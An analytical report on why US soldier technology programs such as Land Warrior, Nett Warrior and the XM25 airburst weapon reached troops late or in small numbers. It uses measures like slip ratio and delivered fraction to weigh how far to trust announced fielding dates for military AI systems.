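# Soldier technology program overruns and what they imply for forecasts of military AI deployment

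## How a fielding date is set, and what counts as fielded

Armies use soldier technology programs to develop and issue computerized equipment for ground troops, including helmet displays, wearable computers, weapons that time or aim their own shots, and small robots and drones. The United States Army has run many of the best-known programs since the 1990s, and other armies, including France's, have run their own. Many of the promised systems reached troops years late or in small numbers, and some never reached them. Armies now announce dates for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons too, and the older programs provide much of the evidence on how far to trust those dates. That evidence has to be read carefully, because a promise to "field" a system by a certain year can mean several different things, and officials set and reset the date many times.

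### From requirement to issue

The Department of Defense's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) is the instruction that governs the Pentagon's traditional acquisition route, which has the same name. A program on this route begins with a requirement, a document in which a military service describes something its forces need to do but cannot. For years, a council of senior officers from all the services also had to approve many of these documents. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 ended that role, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*.

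Analysts next compare the possible solutions, and then a single official, the milestone decision authority, approves goals for cost, performance and schedule. For the largest programs this official is the Pentagon's acquisition chief or a senior acquisition official of the service. The schedule goal is called the "fielding target", and the official must approve it before the program commits money to developing technology. At the next review, Milestone A, the law requires the same official to determine "with a high degree of confidence" that the program's new technology will not delay the fielding target. If it would, engineers must mature that technology outside the program.

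After Milestone A, several competing companies usually build prototypes. At Milestone B, the decision authority formally starts the program and approves its baseline, the plan for cost, schedule and performance against which auditors later measure change. Engineers then finish the detailed design, build the system and test it. Milestone C allows a small first production run, after which ordinary troops use the equipment under realistic conditions in an operational test. For larger systems, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office independent of the program, reports whether the equipment works in combat conditions, whether troops can keep it running and whether it survives attack. The decision authority must have this report before approving full production but isn't bound by its findings.

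After production, an Army system must also pass materiel release, a check that it is safe, suitable and supportable, before units get it. McCallum (2026) explains in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* that a policy signed in 2026 gave this decision to portfolio acquisition executives, new officials who each oversee a group of related programs. The Army first tried a lighter version of the check on 26 programs for six months. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, credits the lighter check with bringing one family of small drones to soldiers more than eight months sooner. The pilot had a control group, but the article gives no figures for the comparison, so the eight months is one program's result.

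Each stage has its own date, announced by different people. Generals and service secretaries give dates in speeches and testimony while a system is still a requirement or a prototype. Program offices put dates in budget requests, and contractors repeat those dates when they win an award. The milestone decision authority approves the date in the baseline. Finally, an operational commander declares initial operational capability (IOC), meaning a first unit can use and maintain the system in its mission.

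Fielding dates set early in a program tend to be optimistic. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), points to a budget process that makes the Pentagon secure years of funding before anyone fully understands what a program will take. Programs then pass their first reviews on incomplete knowledge, with a strong incentive to look on track.

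### The faster routes

Congress created a faster acquisition route in the defense act for fiscal year 2016, and the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* (2019) sets its rules. The route has one path for rapid prototyping and another for rapid fielding. Programs on either path skip milestones A, B and C and aim to finish within five years. The objective of the prototyping path is to field a prototype that works in an operational environment and leaves behind a "residual operational capability", according to *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Pentagon's training school.

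The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) gives the official definition of "residual operational capability" as "any military utility for an operational user that can be fielded". On a plain reading, even a dozen useful prototypes left with one company of soldiers would meet it. Navy guidance from 2018 also lets a program keep its prototypes in the field without entering the rapid fielding path.

A program can therefore finish the middle tier with most of its work still to do. The Air Force began replacing the engines of its B-52 bombers under the middle tier, then moved the program to the traditional route. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the program now expects to provide an initial capability 14 years after it entered the middle tier. GAO blames much of this kind of delay on immature technology. It generally considers a technology immature until it reaches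 level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which requires a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Pentagon policy does not clearly require programs to reach that level before the middle tier's five-year limit starts to run.

An other transaction agreement (OTA) is a type of contract, exempt from most procurement rules, that a program manager can use within either route. It shortens the time to a signed deal and attracts companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. If the Pentagon awarded the prototype work competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a production contract without a new competition. An OTA doesn't shorten engineering, operational testing or unit training. A forecaster can therefore learn from an OTA award when some prototypes are due, but little about when a brigade will carry them.

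### What "fielded" can mean

Suppose an army announces that it will field a new device in 2029. At least five events could make the announcement true.

- Troops receive prototypes for a trial.
- The army has bought the devices and taken delivery from the factory.
- One operational unit has its full set, the event known as first unit equipped.
- A commander declares IOC.
- Every unit on the distribution list has its devices, which the Pentagon calls full operational capability.

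The milestones that might count as fielding can be years apart. Purchase is an especially poor guide to use. The Army's augmented-reality headset program, IVAS, produced nearly 10,000 headsets in its first two versions, but GAO reports that they will go into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs. Initial operational capability (IOC) is a firmer sign of use but still a low bar. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* defines it as the point at which "some units" due to receive a system have it and can employ and maintain it. Each program's requirement document sets the specifics, and the Department of Defense acknowledges in its glossary that each military department defines the term slightly differently. The Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46A tanker in October 2024, but GAO still lists the program as not having reached a related milestone, having the required assets available.

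The word is looser still in ordinary use. A photograph in McCallum's article shows the Army "fielding" a long-range drone at the National Training Center in California, an exercise ground, and the caption gives no quantity. This may well be the start of a wide rollout. But by this usage, a forecast that such drones will be "fielded by mid-2026" has already come true, while predicting that most brigades will have them is much riskier. The sections that follow use *fielding* to mean issuing equipment to ordinary operational units for regular use, and name the milestone whenever a source permits.

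### Slip ratio and delivered fraction

A forecaster mostly needs two numbers. The **slip ratio** is the actual time from program start to a milestone, divided by the time first planned. The **delivered fraction** is the number of units issued to operational troops by the target date, divided by the number first promised.

In a hypothetical example, an army starts a rifle sight program in January 2010 and promises that soldiers will have all 10,000 sights by January 2018.

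| Milestone | First plan | Actual | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with troops | January 2012 | January 2012 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 |
| First unit equipped | January 2014 | January 2016 | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 |
| IOC | January 2015 | January 2018 | 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 |
| All 10,000 issued | January 2018 | Not reached | None yet |

By January 2018 the factory has delivered 6,000 sights and the army has issued 2,500 of them. The delivered fraction counts only issued sights, so it is 2,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.25. An army spokesman could truthfully say that the program met its prototype date and has taken delivery of 60 percent of the order. If the same army then plans to equip the first unit with a second device in four years, a forecaster who relies on the prototype row would expect it on time, while one who relies on the row below would expect it to take six years.

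Both numbers are easy to get wrong, and the errors mostly flatter the program.

**Cancelled programs have no delivery date.** If the army had scrapped the sight in 2015, before issuing any, there would be no first unit equipped and no slip ratio to compute, and leaving the program out would improve any average. Similarly, GAO's mean delivery time for major programs, just over 12 years, leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date. The Navy ended the middle tier effort for its air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile earlier than planned, without delivering any capability, so a table could wrongly list it as early. The Army's M-10 Booker armored vehicle even shows a 62 percent cost decrease, because the Army terminated it. The remedy is to score a program that issued nothing as a delivered fraction of zero, and to print the share of cancelled programs beside any average slip.

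**Revised baselines hide slippage.** Suppose that in 2013 the army approves a new baseline for the sight, with the first unit to be equipped in January 2016, and then meets that date exactly. The slip ratio is 1.0 against the new plan but still 1.5 against the first. Under Pentagon rules, when the estimated IOC date runs past the fielding target, the decision authority reassesses the program and may move the target if there is good reason to. A manager needs a current schedule to work to, but a forecaster needs the original one, because the next program's announced schedule will also be an original.

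Official dates can also hide a delay when they don't move with the actual schedule. The Navy's figures put the Columbia-class submarine's IOC six months late, while the program estimates that the lead boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. The official start date can also be later than the actual start. The Pentagon designated the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle, as a middle tier program in 2018 but counts its five years from 2021, when it first committed funds. If such an effort finished in 2026, it would officially have taken five years, although eight would have passed since its designation.

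**Cutting a program's scope can make it look on time.** If the army cuts its order in 2016 from 10,000 sights to 2,500 and issues the last of them in January 2018, it has delivered its full order on the promised date. The Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate program from 20 ships to two in 2025, though that program was still late. GAO says troubled programs generally make such cuts, scale back what the system can do, and accept flawed equipment years late. Dividing the number delivered by the quantity first promised accounts for missing units but not for missing functions. A sight that was supposed to work at night and doesn't still counts as one sight, so the loss will show up only if someone records what the army dropped.

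A program that drops planned features has not necessarily failed, since GAO itself urges programs to leave out immature technology, issue a basic version soon and improve it later. The new portfolio executives can do this because the Pentagon's strategy lets them shift resources and adjust requirements as missions change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. If they use that power well, more programs will arrive on time with fewer features, and slip ratios from the 2000s will not be directly comparable with those of the late 2020s.

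### Who checks the dates

GAO's annual assessment has the widest coverage. The 2026 edition covered 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, drawing on internal schedule reports, questionnaires to program offices and interviews. But the assessment concentrates on programs with more than about $1 billion in research spending or $4.5 billion in procurement, and many things a soldier wears or carries cost far less. Its totals exclude classified programs, and it has little detail on future efforts until they formally start. It also depends on what the Pentagon files. The department issued no comprehensive set of its standard program reports for fiscal year 2024, so GAO relied in places on reports from December 2023. The figures also omit any date that a general gave in a speech but that never entered a program document.

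DOT&E sees firsthand how equipment performs when troops use it, which GAO mostly learns secondhand. DOT&E covers only programs on its oversight list, and it judges whether a system works, so a late system that passes its test gets a good report. The Pentagon's cost assessment office makes independent cost estimates for major programs before key decisions. The department's inspector general can audit programs from the inside, including those too small for GAO's annual review, but picks cases one at a time. Researchers usually have to go back to old budget requests, testimony and press releases to reconstruct what was first promised for a program.

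### The outside view

The reason to collect such a record comes from psychology. In the late 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who plan a project look at its particular features, imagine the steps to completion, and add up the time. Kahneman later called this the inside view. It goes wrong because a plan can fail in many ways and the planner pictures few of them. The outside view starts with how long similar projects took and leaves the details for later. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned it into a method called reference class forecasting, in which planners gather comparable past projects, look at the spread of their outcomes, and correct the new estimate accordingly. In guidance for the British transport ministry in 2004, he and his colleagues told railway planners to add 40 percent to their budget if they accepted an even chance of overspending,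 and 57 percent if they wanted to reduce that chance to one in five.

The method can be applied to projects other than railways, and to dates as well as costs by using a slip ratio. The hard part is choosing which class of past projects to compare with. An AI-guided drone might belong with soldier electronics, missiles, or commercial software that an army can update overnight, and each of these has its own history of delay. Program managers nearly always believe their project differs from earlier ones, and they are occasionally right.

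## Land Warrior and Nett Warrior

Land Warrior was the US Army's attempt to connect an infantryman's helmet, rifle, radio and computer into one system. Full development began in January 1996, and the Army planned to field the system by September 2000. One battalion took it to war in 2007, a few months after the Army cancelled the program. The program is unusually well documented because auditors examined it twice in the 1990s and two Army officers later interviewed many of the people who had run it.

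### A stopgap becomes the main program

The idea for Land Warrior goes back to James Schoening, a research analyst who in the late 1980s imagined a small wearable computer with a wireless link and a helmet display. By 1990 he and a colleague had a ten-pound version to show at an Army trade fair in Maryland. Senior officers and congressional staff liked it, according to *The Land Warrior Soldier System* (Clifton and Copeland, 2008), a history written by two Army majors at the Naval Postgraduate School.

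The Army then built a demonstrator, the Soldier Integrated Protective Ensemble (SIPE), which soldiers tried at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 1992. A thermal sight on the rifle sent its picture to the helmet display, so a soldier could fire around a corner without exposing his head. The crude electronics weighed 41 pounds, not counting ammunition or water, with the computer, radio and GPS unit at 18 pounds, the helmet display at 8 and its power supply at 15. Sending one still image took 45 to 75 seconds and could shut the system down.

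The Army called SIPE a success, and Clifton and Copeland report that the soldiers who used it were in awe. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1996) is much less favorable. It reports that in many test conditions soldiers wearing SIPE did no better than soldiers with standard equipment, and that the helmet was so heavy and unbalanced that a prone soldier typically couldn't lift his head to fire. These accounts are compatible, since SIPE showed that engineers could connect the parts, but the tests gave little reason to think that connecting them made infantry fight better. The Army approved the need for Land Warrior in September 1993 anyway.

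Land Warrior was to give each soldier a computer, a radio and a GPS receiver, worn on a load-carrying harness, and a helmet with a night-vision sensor and a small display in front of one eye. The rifle would carry a video sight, a thermal sight, a laser rangefinder and a digital compass. Cables would connect the equipment, and the soldier would also get new body armor and protective clothing. He would be able to see where his own side was and where others had reported the enemy, and to send messages and pictures to his commander. The Army planned to spend $20.8 billion over six years from fiscal 2000 to put its whole force on a shared digital network, and Land Warrior was meant to connect the infantry to it.

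The Army called the need urgent, and in 1996 its officials told GAO that they wanted to get whatever improvements they could to soldiers as soon as possible. The Army planned to start production with the technology that was mature at the time and add the rest later. It planned a first batch of 4,800 sets for about $300 million, though officials then described that sum as a "buy-in" that might equip one division.

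This made some sense originally, when Land Warrior was a stopgap and the Army planned a more advanced successor called Generation II. In November 1995 congressional negotiators objected that the Army seemed to be buying two competing systems and told it to speed up Generation II. In March 1996 the Army instead ended Generation II as a separate program and folded its research into Land Warrior, which became the main system but kept its short schedule.

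### The 1996 audit

GAO anticipated most of the later problems in its first audit of the program, published in September 1996, eight months into development. The Army expected to finish development in December 1998 and approve production in January 1999. A bidder's protest had delayed the start by six months, and the Army made up the time by overlapping the engineers' tests with the operational test. GAO warned that fully developed prototypes might not exist until the operational test, in August and September 1998. If troops found a serious fault then, engineers would have about four months to fix it before the production decision.

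The Army also had no plan to find out whether Land Warrior made soldiers more effective. SIPE had been tested against standard equipment, but the Army intended to judge Land Warrior mainly against its own requirements document, so the system could pass without outperforming what soldiers already had. GAO asked for a direct comparison with standard equipment.

The Army also had not decided how many sets it needed or which soldiers should get them. A draft figure of 34,000 sets, costing $1.4 billion, emerged only while GAO was collecting comments on its findings. That cost was more than twice the threshold for Category II, the Pentagon's middle tier of oversight, but the Army was running Land Warrior in Category III, the lowest tier.

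The Department of Defense agreed with the recommendations. Three years later, GAO found that the Army had set the quantity at 34,000 and moved the program up to Category II. But the Army had not shown that the technology worked, that the system could connect to the digital network, or that soldiers wearing it outperformed soldiers without it.

### What failed in April 1998

The original Land Warrior schedule depended on mature technology, but the program drifted far from that plan. GAO's follow-up audit, *Battlefield Automation* (1999), includes a comparison of designs that lists special Land Warrior versions of the software, wiring, video sight, rangefinder, helmet, body armor, harness, computer and radios. Engineers had to develop each of these before the whole set could work.

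When soldiers wore early equipment in the field in late 1996, the pack rode up against the back of the helmet, so they again struggled to raise their heads and fire while prone. When they rolled onto their backs, the bulk held them off the ground and left them briefly helpless, which testers compared to a turtle on its shell. The battery for the computer and radio lasted less than 2 of the required 12 hours. By 1999 batteries lasted 4 or 5 hours. A newer lithium type had reached 12 hours in controlled tests, but nobody had field-tested it in a complete Land Warrior set.

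In April 1998 the contractor, Raytheon, delivered prototypes for basic certification, and they failed three tests.

- **Parachuting.** The computer and radio didn't fit under a parachute, so each jumper had to carry them in a bag on a tether. The load took up too much room in the aircraft, several soldiers got tangled in it while preparing to jump, and the shock of landing broke hardware.
- **Electromagnetic interference.** The cables and connectors gave off more radiation than the military standard allowed, enough to risk disturbing other electronics nearby. Program officials said that such problems were common in development.
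- **Immersion.** Water leaked into the computer, both kinds of radio and the helmet display.

These were ordinary demands on infantry equipment, since soldiers jump from aircraft, wade through water and work close to other radios. The Army rejected the prototypes. In August 1998 it proposed keeping the design and fielding it about 15 months late, but never carried out that plan. In early 1999 it started over with a commercial computer, a commercial wireless card and the load-carrying frame that the rest of the Army was adopting. It also took over Raytheon's job of making the parts work together. The new fielding date was fiscal 2004 at the earliest.

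By then, the estimate for the same 34,000 sets had risen from $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, or from about $41,000 to about $62,000 a set. DOT&E's *Land Warrior*, the Pentagon testing office's entry on the program for fiscal 1999, gave a similar total of $2.03 billion. Neither figure included the additional $1.4 billion the Army expected to spend on operating the sets, more than half of it for supplying, storing and disposing of batteries.

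By 1999 the Army had also raised its target for a soldier's total load from 80 pounds to 91. A soldier's load with Land Warrior came to about 90.5 pounds. Officials said the older number was an estimate and that they had since weighed what soldiers carry on a long patrol. That may well be right, but without the change Land Warrior would have missed the requirement.

### The missing link and the weak oversight

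Land Warrior was supposed to connect the infantryman to everyone else, but in 1999 it couldn't. In December 1996 the Army had required it to work with Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below, the Army's main digital command system for brigades and smaller units. That software came from a program concerned mostly with trucks and tanks, which have engines to power a computer and room to cool it. To run it, the soldier's computer needed more memory and therefore more cooling, which both added weight. The two systems also used different operating systems.

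In March 1999 the Army's digitization office granted Land Warrior a waiver that postponed the problem. The program had to submit a plan for connecting to the command system, but it hadn't done so by the end of November. GAO recommended that the Army prove the link worked before fielding any sets. The Pentagon refused, arguing that Land Warrior was a weapon system first and did not need to run the whole command program. GAO replied that it had asked for the two systems to communicate, which they could do without sharing software. GAO's argument was stronger, because a set that could not receive data from higher command would give a soldier little of the shared picture that was a main reason to buy it.

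Oversight had also fallen behind again. The program's estimated research cost of $588.8 million was far above the $355 million threshold for Category I, the top tier. Managers of Category I programs must report regularly on cost, schedule and performance, and senior Pentagon officials review any program that breaches its agreed limits. Army officials said in November 1998 that they were reclassifying the program, but the change came only in 2002.

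It is hard to say how much the lower category harmed the program. GAO conceded that a classification can't solve technical problems, and the version the Army was testing when the program reached Category I failed anyway. But earlier reporting might have revealed the problems sooner, because Land Warrior stayed in Category II through the schedule delays of 1997 and the failed tests of 1998.

GAO also wanted to send the program back a phase, to build working prototypes before going further. The Pentagon objected that this would add a delay of one or two years, though the program had already slipped by four. In December 1999 GAO concluded that the Army was still as far from fielding Land Warrior as it had been at the start of the work. When the program entered full development in January 1996, the Army had 56 months to go until its planned fielding date. In February 1999, when it revised the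 plan to field the system in fiscal 2004, the start of that year was also 56 months away.

According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2000), auditors listed Land Warrior among 56 systems that might not be ready by 2004. They also found that the Army had already decided to cut soldiers based on the expected capabilities of some of those systems.

### Three more tries

In September 2000, the month the Army had originally planned to field Land Warrior, 45 paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division wore prototypes in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They parachuted in at night to seize an airfield, attacked a mock village and laid an ambush. Clifton and Copeland report that the platoon assembled in the dark in record time and scored well for navigation and for knowing where its own people were. The soldiers had trained on the equipment for several weeks at Fort Benning, which later testers didn't always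 get to do.

The next version came from a consortium of companies working under an other transaction agreement. In January 2003 the 75th Ranger Regiment, which was due to receive the first sets, found it unsuitable. Chris Augustine, a sergeant who represented users on the program, told Clifton and Copeland that the Rangers had little training with it, and suspected that the Army's soldier equipment office wanted it to fail. The officers who ran that office and the program denied this and said the Rangers had been properly trained. Whoever was right, Army testers working with different soldiers had already judged the system unreliable in late 2002. The commercial design wasn't tough enough for the field and couldn't connect to the Army's network. The 1999 switch to off-the-shelf parts had not kept the program on schedule.

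The Army halted production of 140 sets and dissolved the consortium agreement. Category I programs could not use such agreements for major development in any case, so the promotion to Category I that GAO had wanted also ruled out the faster contract. On January 30, 2003, General Dynamics won a conventional contract to build the next version for units with Stryker armored vehicles. The Army now aimed to equip the first of these units in fiscal 2009.

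The Army also kept changing the requirements. In 2001 an Army general recommended tying Land Warrior to Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles that then existed only as a concept. The Army approved the rewritten requirements in November 2002. Price was another problem, at about $32,000 a set in 2001. The office that represented soldiers wanted a set for every infantryman, including the rifle sights, while the program's managers wanted to give up some features to lower the cost.

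From 2003 the Army invested in a cheaper handheld computer for leaders, the Dismounted Battle Command System. Soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division tested it at Fort Drum, New York, in August 2005 and found it too big, too heavy and too much work. The division's light infantry also lacked the basic digital network the device needed. The Army returned to Land Warrior because of this failure.

Land Warrior had survived because of a trial in late 2004 that resembled what GAO had asked for eight years earlier. One squad with Land Warrior and one with standard equipment did the same tasks at Fort Benning. Clifton and Copeland call the result a success, although the office that organized the trial was also the system's strongest advocate. The result persuaded the Army's second most senior general, Richard Cody, who recommended equipping one battalion with 440 sets.

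### Cancelled, then sent to Iraq

The battalion was the 4th Battalion, 9th Infantry Regiment, at Fort Lewis, Washington. It received its sets by May 2006 and finished initial training at the end of June. In July the program invited senior visitors to a demonstration, timed to influence the Army's budget. The demonstration went badly, and the scouts who took part complained of the equipment's weight, its cables, the space it took up on their vests, the rifle's video sight and the unreliable communications.

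The program manager then changed his approach. He assigned each company retired sergeants who knew the system, to help fit it into ordinary training and report complaints back. Soldiers' requests went onto a "top ten" list, and General Dynamics' engineers began with changes they could make within a day or a week. At a second demonstration that autumn, the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel W. W. Prior, said he wanted to take Land Warrior to Iraq.

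Clifton and Copeland say the Army terminated Land Warrior in November 2006, largely because of the impression left by the July demonstration. Senior leaders also saw a program that had run for more than a decade, gone over budget and fielded nothing in quantity. The decision became public in February 2007 with the budget request for the next fiscal year. The Pentagon's testing office had judged the battalion's version "on track" to be effective and suitable.

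The Army let Prior's battalion keep its sets, and the battalion went to Iraq around the start of May 2007 for a 15-month tour. The program manager shipped every spare part he had and sent a support team of 21, including contractors. Cancellation seems to have sped up his work, because with fewer officials overseeing it, he could make changes in weeks that would normally have taken months.

Soldiers kept the map in the eyepiece, which showed them where they and their fellow units were. They marked it for one another with digital "tactical chemlights", named after the glow sticks troops use to mark positions. One member of the battalion called the system "one piece of equipment that we won't leave the FOB [forward operating base] without". Soldiers had little use for the rifle's video sight, which was supposed to let them shoot around corners. The Army's representatives had promoted that feature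 for years. Colonel Jim Riley, who later represented users, thought the Army had nearly lost the whole program because of the emphasis on it. He thought the system's real value was in letting a leader direct people he couldn't see.

There are reasons to discount the praise. The battalion had spent a year shaping the equipment and had a dedicated team to keep it running, which few units would ever get. Prior wrote that the system had helped his soldiers dominate the enemy in fighting on foot, but there was no matched battalion without it to compare them with. Clifton and Copeland were not outsiders either. Copeland had worked in the office that championed Land Warrior and was about to join its successor program. Better evidence comes from the 5th Brigade of the 2nd Infantry Division, which had less reason to defend the system and whose soldiers would have to carry the extra weight. The brigade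 formally requested the system in September 2007, and Congress paid for it in May 2008.

By 2009, the Army owned the first battalion's sets and was adding enough for one brigade. If it bought 440 for each of that brigade's three infantry battalions, it would have had about 1,760 in all.

### Nett Warrior

Land Warrior's successor was called Ground Soldier System and Ground Soldier Ensemble, among other names, before it became Nett Warrior. The Army approved the need for it in February 2009, according to *The Nett Warrior System* (Rosen and Walsh, 2011), a second history from the Naval Postgraduate School. It began as a wearable set much like Land Warrior, which had been getting lighter, from 15.4 pounds for the sets in Iraq to just under 10 for a squad leader's version from 2009.

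Soldiers tested Nett Warrior in October and November 2010, and the Army's test command published its assessment in May 2011. By the end of that year the program had turned to a much smaller design, a handheld device like a smartphone with a military radio. It dropped the eyepiece, the wearable computer and the idea that every infantryman needed a set, so only leaders would carry the device. This settled the 2003 argument in favor of the cheaper side, though the new device was roughly the kind that had failed at Fort Drum. The consumer market had changed in the meantime, and soldiers had complained for years that they could buy a phone with GPS while a program dating from 1996 had given them almost nothing.

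The Army began issuing phone-based sets to brigades around 2013, about twenty years after it approved the need for Land Warrior. It returned to a head-mounted display with IVAS, its augmented-reality headset.

### The slip ratio and the delivered fraction

The first plan allowed 56 months from the start of development in January 1996 to fielding in September 2000. The table compares later dates with that plan and assumes the earliest possible revised date, the first month of fiscal 2004.

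| Milestone | Date | Months from start | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding, first plan | September 2000 | 56 | 1.0 |
| Fielding, revised plan | October 2003 | 93 | 93 ÷ 56 = 1.7 |
| First combat use | May 2007 | 136 | 136 ÷ 56 = 2.4 |

Anyone who knew of the 1999 delay and accepted the new date would have been badly wrong again. In February 1999, the Army expected to need 56 months to get a battalion into combat with the system, but it took 99, a slip ratio of 1.8. This second forecast was only a little better than the first, even though the program had learned a great deal about its technology by then.

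The ratio of actual to planned time also depends on the starting date. Counting from September 1993, when the Army approved the need, the plan was 84 months and the actual time was 164, a ratio of just under 2.0 instead of 2.4. The delay is six years and eight months either way. A forecaster should therefore apply the 2.4 only to planned time counted from the start of full development, because applying it to a plan that includes the earlier years would exaggerate the delay.

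The battalion had its Land Warrior sets more than two years before the 2003 plan's goal of fiscal 2009. The program was early against that new baseline, but the comparison hides its previous failure.

Even a slip ratio of 2.4 makes the program look better than it was, because the system that reached Iraq was not the one the Army had promised. A different contractor built it to a different design, and it went to a single battalion with its own repair team after the Army had cancelled the program. By a strict standard, one could say that the 1996 version of Land Warrior never arrived and so has no slip ratio.

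The Army had fielded no sets by September 2000, since the paratroopers at Fort Polk were taking part in a trial, and it had still fielded none by the revised date. If all 440 planned sets went with the battalion in 2007, the Army had delivered 1.3 percent of the 34,000 sets. A generous count of 1,760 sets for 2009 raises the share to about 5 percent. The battalion's 440 sets would be 9 percent of the first batch of 4,800.

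The Nett Warrior phones belong in the count for a forecast of when infantry leaders would see their units on a digital map, but not for a forecast of when 34,000 infantrymen would wear a computer and helmet display and carry a networked rifle.

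## The XM25 airburst weapon and the TALOS powered suit

While engineers struggled with Land Warrior, the Army was also developing a rifle to go with it, the Objective Individual Combat Weapon, or XM29. It combined a standard 5.56mm carbine with a launcher for small shells that would burst in the air above an enemy behind cover. The Army never issued the XM29, but the launcher became a separate weapon, the XM25, which soldiers carried on patrol in Afghanistan before the Army terminated the program in 2018. In early 2019, US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the elite units of all the services, said it would not field TALOS, the powered suit of armor it had been developing.

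### A rifle that weighed too much

The Army approved the need for the XM29 in December 1993, three months after Land Warrior, and made it a formal program in March 2000, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Program Management of the Objective Individual Combat Weapon Increment I* (2006). Between those dates, the Army paid for prototypes meant to show that the technology was ready.

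Webb (2002), *An Analysis of the Transition of the Objective Individual Combat Weapon*, a thesis by an Army major, reports that the weapon's prototypes failed government tests in the fall of 1999 on weight, safety and the chance of disabling an enemy. Webb estimates that the prototype weighed about 21 pounds, against a limit of 14. The excess is less damning than it looks, because an M4 carbine with every available attachment weighed about 19.5 pounds. But the prototype still lacked its thermal sight and television camera, and its builders had already used titanium and beryllium to save weight.

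Accuracy was as big a problem. The launcher's 20mm shell had a claimed lethal radius of about 3 meters, but the error in estimating the range to a stationary target in the open was 6.6 meters. Even if a soldier did everything right, the shell could burst too far away to hurt anyone.

The Army continued the program. StrategyPage (1999), a military news site, described a 19-pound weapon with a computer and a laser rangefinder. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2000) reported a $95 million contract for Alliant Techsystems and a plan to give the rifle to four soldiers in every nine-man squad, at about $10,000 per rifle.

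In September 2001 the XM29 missed its weight limit again. In January 2003 the Army's soldier equipment office proposed developing its two halves separately, as a carbine (the XM8) and an airburst launcher (the XM25), and joining them later. The carbine was supposed to reach its first unit by the end of September 2005. The inspector general found that the office had spent $33.3 million on it without an approved requirement, and the Army dropped it. In October 2005 the Army also cancelled the XM29 but kept the XM25.

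The launcher's caliber had meanwhile grown from 20mm to 25mm. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Airbursting Fuze Technology Used for the Objective Individual Combat Weapon* (2007) describes a study predicting that the larger shell would be heavier but more lethal. The Army also wanted the XM25 to share a fuze with a new machine gun, which might have saved $107.5 million. The two contractors could not agree on exchanging proprietary data, and after about seven months the Army told Alliant to go back to its own design. In March 2006 the Army returned the XM25 to early technology development.

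### How the airburst works

A rifle bullet can't hit a man crouching behind a wall, but the XM25's shell flies just past the wall and explodes above him. In *Army testing XM-25 'smart' high-explosive weapon for Soldiers*, Lehner (2009), the officer managing the program, gives the steps for hitting an enemy one meter behind a wall.

1. The gunner points the laser at the top of the wall and gets a distance of 451 meters.
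2. A computer in the sight allows for temperature, air pressure and the shell's flight path, and shows a corrected aiming point.
3. The gunner presses a button to add one meter.
4. When he pulls the trigger, the computer sets the shell in the chamber to explode at 452 meters.
5. The shell arms itself 30 meters from the gun, clears the wall and explodes.

Lehner says that aiming and firing take under five seconds and the flight takes two and a half. In *XM25 Counter Defilade Target Engagement system may lose 'X' by next August*, Lopez (2013) explains that the shell measures distance by counting its turns after it leaves the barrel. Grooves in the barrel spin the shell at a known rate, so the number of turns corresponds to the distance traveled.

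The XM25's airburst method depends on a good laser reading and a good estimate of how far the enemy is behind a wall. In a 2009 trial, a sergeant with five minutes' instruction put his first shell through a window 200 meters away. The program office claimed, citing its own studies, that the XM25 was 300 percent more effective than the weapons squads already had.

### Five prototypes in Afghanistan

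In November 2009 the Army planned to buy more than 12,500 XM25s, enough for one in each infantry squad and Special Forces team. Purchases were to start in 2012, the first date set for the XM25 as a separate weapon. In late 2010 the Army sent prototypes to Afghanistan for what it called a "forward operational assessment".

Defense Review (2010), a trade site, reported that the Army had "started fielding prototype versions" of the XM25. The Register (2010), a technology news site, had covered the weapon skeptically for years, but wrote that the Army might issue it to every squad from 2014, since it was now in combat "for real". Army Recognition (2011) reported that in October 2011 soldiers in Afghanistan were testing five prototypes. Nearly three years after the first patrols, the program manager told Lopez that the XM25 was "not yet ready for fielding".

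The program manager's view is the better one for scoring forecasts. The Army sent five hand-built weapons, 0.04 percent of the planned 12,500, to learn whether the design worked. The question "Will US soldiers use an airburst weapon in combat by 2012?" therefore resolves yes, but "Will the Army field one to its infantry squads by 2014?" resolves no. Combat use did not show that fielding was close. Even the battalion that took Land Warrior to Iraq had only about 1 percent of the planned sets.

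The weapon also malfunctioned during the trial, in June 2011, April 2012 and February 2013, causing minor injuries to its operators. In the last case, it fed two rounds at once and the primer of one went off. The Army then halted the trial.

The cause of the malfunction is disputed. The Pentagon's inspector general blamed poor training, and Army officials replied that soldiers had tested the training beforehand. The program office then redesigned both the weapon and its ammunition and reported no similar malfunction afterward, so the design was probably at least part of the problem.

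### An audit with the numbers blacked out

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *XM25 Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Performance Problems Continue* (2016) is the fullest public account of the program's last years. The Army had planned to decide on initial production in the last quarter of 2011, but by 2016 it expected to decide five years late, in the last quarter of that year.

The 2013 malfunction caused some of the delay by pushing government testing from early fiscal 2013 to 2014. The Army then removed production money from its fiscal 2015 and 2016 budgets and added two years of development. In the 2014 tests, soldiers fired five weapons at 100, 300 and 500 meters. The published audit blacks out the results, but it describes later changes to the weapon and ammunition to improve performance at 500 meters and reduce misfires, so the XM25 had presumably fallen short on both.

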